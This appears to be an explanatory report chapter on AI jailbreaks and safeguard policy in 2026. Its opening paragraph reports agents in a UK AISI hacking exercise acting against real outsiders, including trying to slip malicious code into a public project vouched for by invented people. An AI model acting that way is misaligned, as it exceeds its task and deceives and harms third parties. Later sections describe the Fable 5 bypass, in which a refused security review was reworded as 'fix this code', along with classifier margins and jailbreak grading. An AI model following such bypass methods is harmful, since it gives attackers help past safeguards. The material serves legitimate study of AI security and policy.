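Safety training is also supposed to keep a model within its task when nobody is trying to mislead it, and an accident at UK AISI in July 2026 tested this. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The researchers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as they usually did to measure what a model can do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unrequested actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos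 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected it. The models had not been jailbroken. They were pursuing a hard task that some prompts wrongly made look impossible by legitimate means, so a high score for resisting jailbreaks would not have predicted what they did. AISI cautions that the settings were unusual and that it can't be sure the agents always knew they were acting in the real world. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Its researchers now plan to restrict internet access and monitor runs as they happen, so that they no longer rely on a model's restraint to contain it.

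## June to November 2026: a jailbreak takes Claude Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, because it considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled experts. Three days later, the US government restricted both because of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew them from all users.

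### Eighteen days of export controls

The report came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised security concerns with senior officials, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). The White House then asked the National Security Agency to help review the matter. The agency replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White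 House* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening.

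Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. An export control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power before. The legal basis was also in doubt. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which the department did not count remote use of software as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

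On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

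### What the bypass was

The administration and Anthropic gave accounts of the bypass that are hard to reconcile. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

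Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) instead describes "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Amazon has not given its own version, and its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its security advice and that it keeps those discussions private. ITPro reports that Jassy's concerns were about the abilities of frontier models in general.

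The most detailed description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic showed her the research paper and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. They gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model and requested a security review, which Fable 5 declined to do. When they changed the request to "fix this code", the models produced fixes. After several more manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

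To test a fix properly, a script usually has to trigger the flaw in the old code but not in the new code. This may be why Moussouris describes tests for patches while Anthropic describes a demonstration of an exploit.

Anthropic later gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes their argument that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. But according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read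 the paper.

All of this is good evidence that the code flaws in the paper were easy to find. It is weaker evidence about whether the same request would give an attacker the abilities that set Mythos apart, which was what the administration feared. Code with known and planted flaws is a poor test of those abilities, because weaker models can find such flaws too. A better test would ask Fable 5 to fix code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, and check whether it still did so.

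There was already other evidence that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own report on the model. According to that report, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

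### Attackers and defenders who ask for the same thing

A company that asks a model to fix its code wants to remove the flaws before someone exploits them. An attacker who has copied the same code can make the same request and read the fixes to learn where the flaws are. Bayes's rule shows how much a developer can learn from the request itself. If $r$ is its text, then

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid r)}{P(\text{defender}\mid r)}=\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}\times\frac{P(r\mid\text{attacker})}{P(r\mid\text{defender})}.$$

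Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker (an invented figure) and the rest are defenders. If attackers are 10,000 times as likely as defenders to ask for working ransomware, someone who asks for it is about equally likely to be either, and the developer has a good reason to refuse. But if attackers and defenders are equally likely to write "fix this code", the odds that the user is an attacker stay at 1 to 9,999. Refusing would turn away 9,999 defenders for every attacker. A better classifier would not change this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. As with forbidden results assembled from permitted pieces, the model can respond sensibly to every request and still help an attacker.

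The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a general argument of this kind two years earlier, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that whether an output is harmful depends on the context in which someone uses it. The model often lacks that context, and an adversary can withhold it, so developers can't leave questions about misuse to the model, however well they train it. For example, an email that urges an employee to open a link before a deadline could be an ordinary reminder or the start of a fraud, depending on the page behind the link, which may never be in the model's input.

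Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The reply is strongest for requests that are harmful in almost any context. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for ready-to-use ransomware, so a model can refuse without knowing who is asking. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data doesn't require knowing the context either.

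Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 combine both views. In July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that they are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
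| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Cullen's point fits the top row, although Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. Narayanan and Kapoor's point fits the next row, where Anthropic writes that the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A model can't reliably learn either fact from a prompt.

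"Fix this code" could belong in any of the lower three rows. The request is benign if the code contains a simple mistake, but if it contains a flaw that only the best models can find, the same words could produce the kind of discovery Anthropic wants to block. A classifier that reads only the request would have to determine how hard the flaw is to find before anyone has found it. A classifier that also reads the answer has a better chance, but it still has to determine whether other models could have found the flaw, and that can change whenever a competitor releases a new model.

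### The patch and its price

Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company also says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

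The classifier is a patch in the same sense as those of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier recognizes a kind of request but leaves the model's ability to find the flaws intact, so it does not block undiscovered techniques.

The fallback also makes the patch seem an odd response to this report. Opus 4.8 could also find the same vulnerabilities, so a user whose request the classifier blocks may get much the same help from the older model. The classifier protects against something more serious only if "fix this code" would also have worked on harder flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. The administration feared that it would have, and Anthropic denied it.

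The patch hinders defenders because the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in its announcement. Moussouris had predicted that any fix for the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, and after the relaunch complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs. CyberScoop reported that even at launch, security workers had joked online about basic defensive tasks that Fable 5 would not do.

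Some of this overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for how dangerous they look, and harmful ones normally score 75 or more. If the developer blocks everything above 70, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points would let through a request that normally scores 80. If the developer blocks everything above 40 instead, the classifier would still block that request, because the jailbreak only lowers its score to 60. The jailbreak would let through requests that normally score 50, but these are probably harmless. To get the most dangerous requests through, an attacker would need a jailbreak that lowers scores by much more.

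Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they reach past this margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do a specific harmful task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. The company classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

The margin helps to the extent that dangerous requests look dangerous. A request to write ransomware normally does, however an attacker words it, so the attacker has to lower its score a lot to get below 40. But a request to fix code looks harmless and may score below 40 without any trick. To catch such requests, Anthropic has to extend the margin to ordinary programming, as the new classifier does.

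### Rating a jailbreak by what it provides

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. If that is right, finding a jailbreak is not enough reason to withdraw a model, and the company warned that a rule of withdrawing models over any jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. But Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify a withdrawal. Both Anthropic and CNAS proposed a way to decide that summer.

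CNAS proposes that officials assess how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working during long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The government would then choose a response based on that assessment, ranging from asking for a patch to restricting access by verified identity or cutting off public access.

Anthropic's July draft rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one before. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily someone can learn the technique. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor is rated 0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating that graders may raise but not lower, for example when a jailbreak exploits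 a basic ability that would take a long time to patch.

Anthropic illustrates how the rating depends on when it is made with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have rated highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

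In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a similar draft for the whole industry. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) had acknowledged in February that companies find it hard to set thresholds for cyber risk and develop safeguards against it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains the four scores, each from 0 to 3.

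| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Abilities close to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, without redesigning the jailbreak |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated task with little effort |
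| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the others measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it limits how much the other scores can change the rating. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful and is a matter for ordinary security practice. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the draft on different jailbreaks and take comments until December 21. The Forum advises against relying on the draft until then.

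Anthropic's evidence suggests a capability gain score of 0 for the Fable 5 bypass, while the administration's description suggests a 3. The framework doesn't determine which score is right, but it replaces an argument about the word "jailbreak" with a question that a test could answer. The technique would presumably score a 3 for ease of discovery, because newspapers have been reporting it since June, but that score would hardly matter in this case.

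Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to measure what it adds, but it can leave companies with no strong reason to fix a weakness they share. If several companies' models can be jailbroken to do the same harmful task, each company can give its own jailbreak a low score by pointing to the others. A new open-weight model with weak safeguards would lower the scores for everyone, even though it could increase the total harm. The draft also covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it offers no guidance on jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

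### Who hears about a jailbreak

A rating also depends on who assigns it and on whether the developer hears about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. Both ran bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks. Researchers had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company graded their work by criteria they could not see. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, so they have a reason to rate jailbreaks as less serious. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

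After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic loosened its disclosure rules, but only for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can now submit one through a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Submissions are unpaid, and jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons remain under the stricter rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk.

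They propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company and the government at the same time, and allow publication after a limited time. Ordinary software has had something like this since 1988, when the Software Engineering Institute's coordination centre began handling reports of flaws. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. Google has objected that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across many disciplines. The objection is strong for a request like "fix this code", which developers may be unable to block without also blocking defenders. It is less convincing for the many jailbreaks that a developer can block after seeing a few examples.

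CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a clearinghouse, which might have changed the events of June. Amazon's findings reached senior officials while Anthropic and the government still disagreed about how serious the findings were, and the officials had no standing procedure for reproducing the attack on other models.

### What vetting users can secure

If a developer can't tell from the text of a request whether the sender is an attacker, it can look for other evidence. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to organizations it has selected. The government's June 26 exemption initially covered a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI also restricts the strongest cyber abilities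 of GPT-6 Astra.

In terms of Bayes's rule, vetting lowers the prior probability that a user is an attacker. If only one vetted user in a million is an attacker, a developer can answer "fix this code" with much more confidence than if one in 10,000 is. The developer also knows who holds each account, so it can trace misuse more easily and close the account. Like the bank's login, vetting does not depend on how a request is worded.

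But a login shows only that someone has the right credentials. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to gain unauthorized access to the restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article cites a report that the White House acted in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from inside China.

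Leaks become more likely as more people get access. If, hypothetically, each account independently had a 0.1% chance of being stolen or misused in a year, the chance of at least one such case would be about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. Keeping access narrow therefore conflicts with giving it to the many defenders who need it. Moussouris wants the widest possible access for defenders, arguing that guardrails that make bugs harder for a model to find do not remove the bugs. A short list of trusted partners also favours large organizations, but small companies and volunteers maintain much of the software that attackers target.

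The June order restricted people based on their nationality, which is a poor measure of trustworthiness. It barred Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from their own research, as an export control specialist complained to Reuters, but did not restrict American criminals.

Vetting a person also doesn't establish that a particular task is legitimate. A penetration tester may have permission to attack one client's network but not another's. The developer would have to check the authorization for each job, or watch what the user does over time. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that their holders had used AI for all 14 stages of an attack in a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The company chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, so the study can't show how many attackers it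 missed. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this policy harmed its relations with customers.

Vetting users also does not protect against prompt injection. A vetted security analyst might ask Mythos 5 to examine a stranger's code that contains hidden instructions, and the model would read them with fewer safeguards than the public version has.
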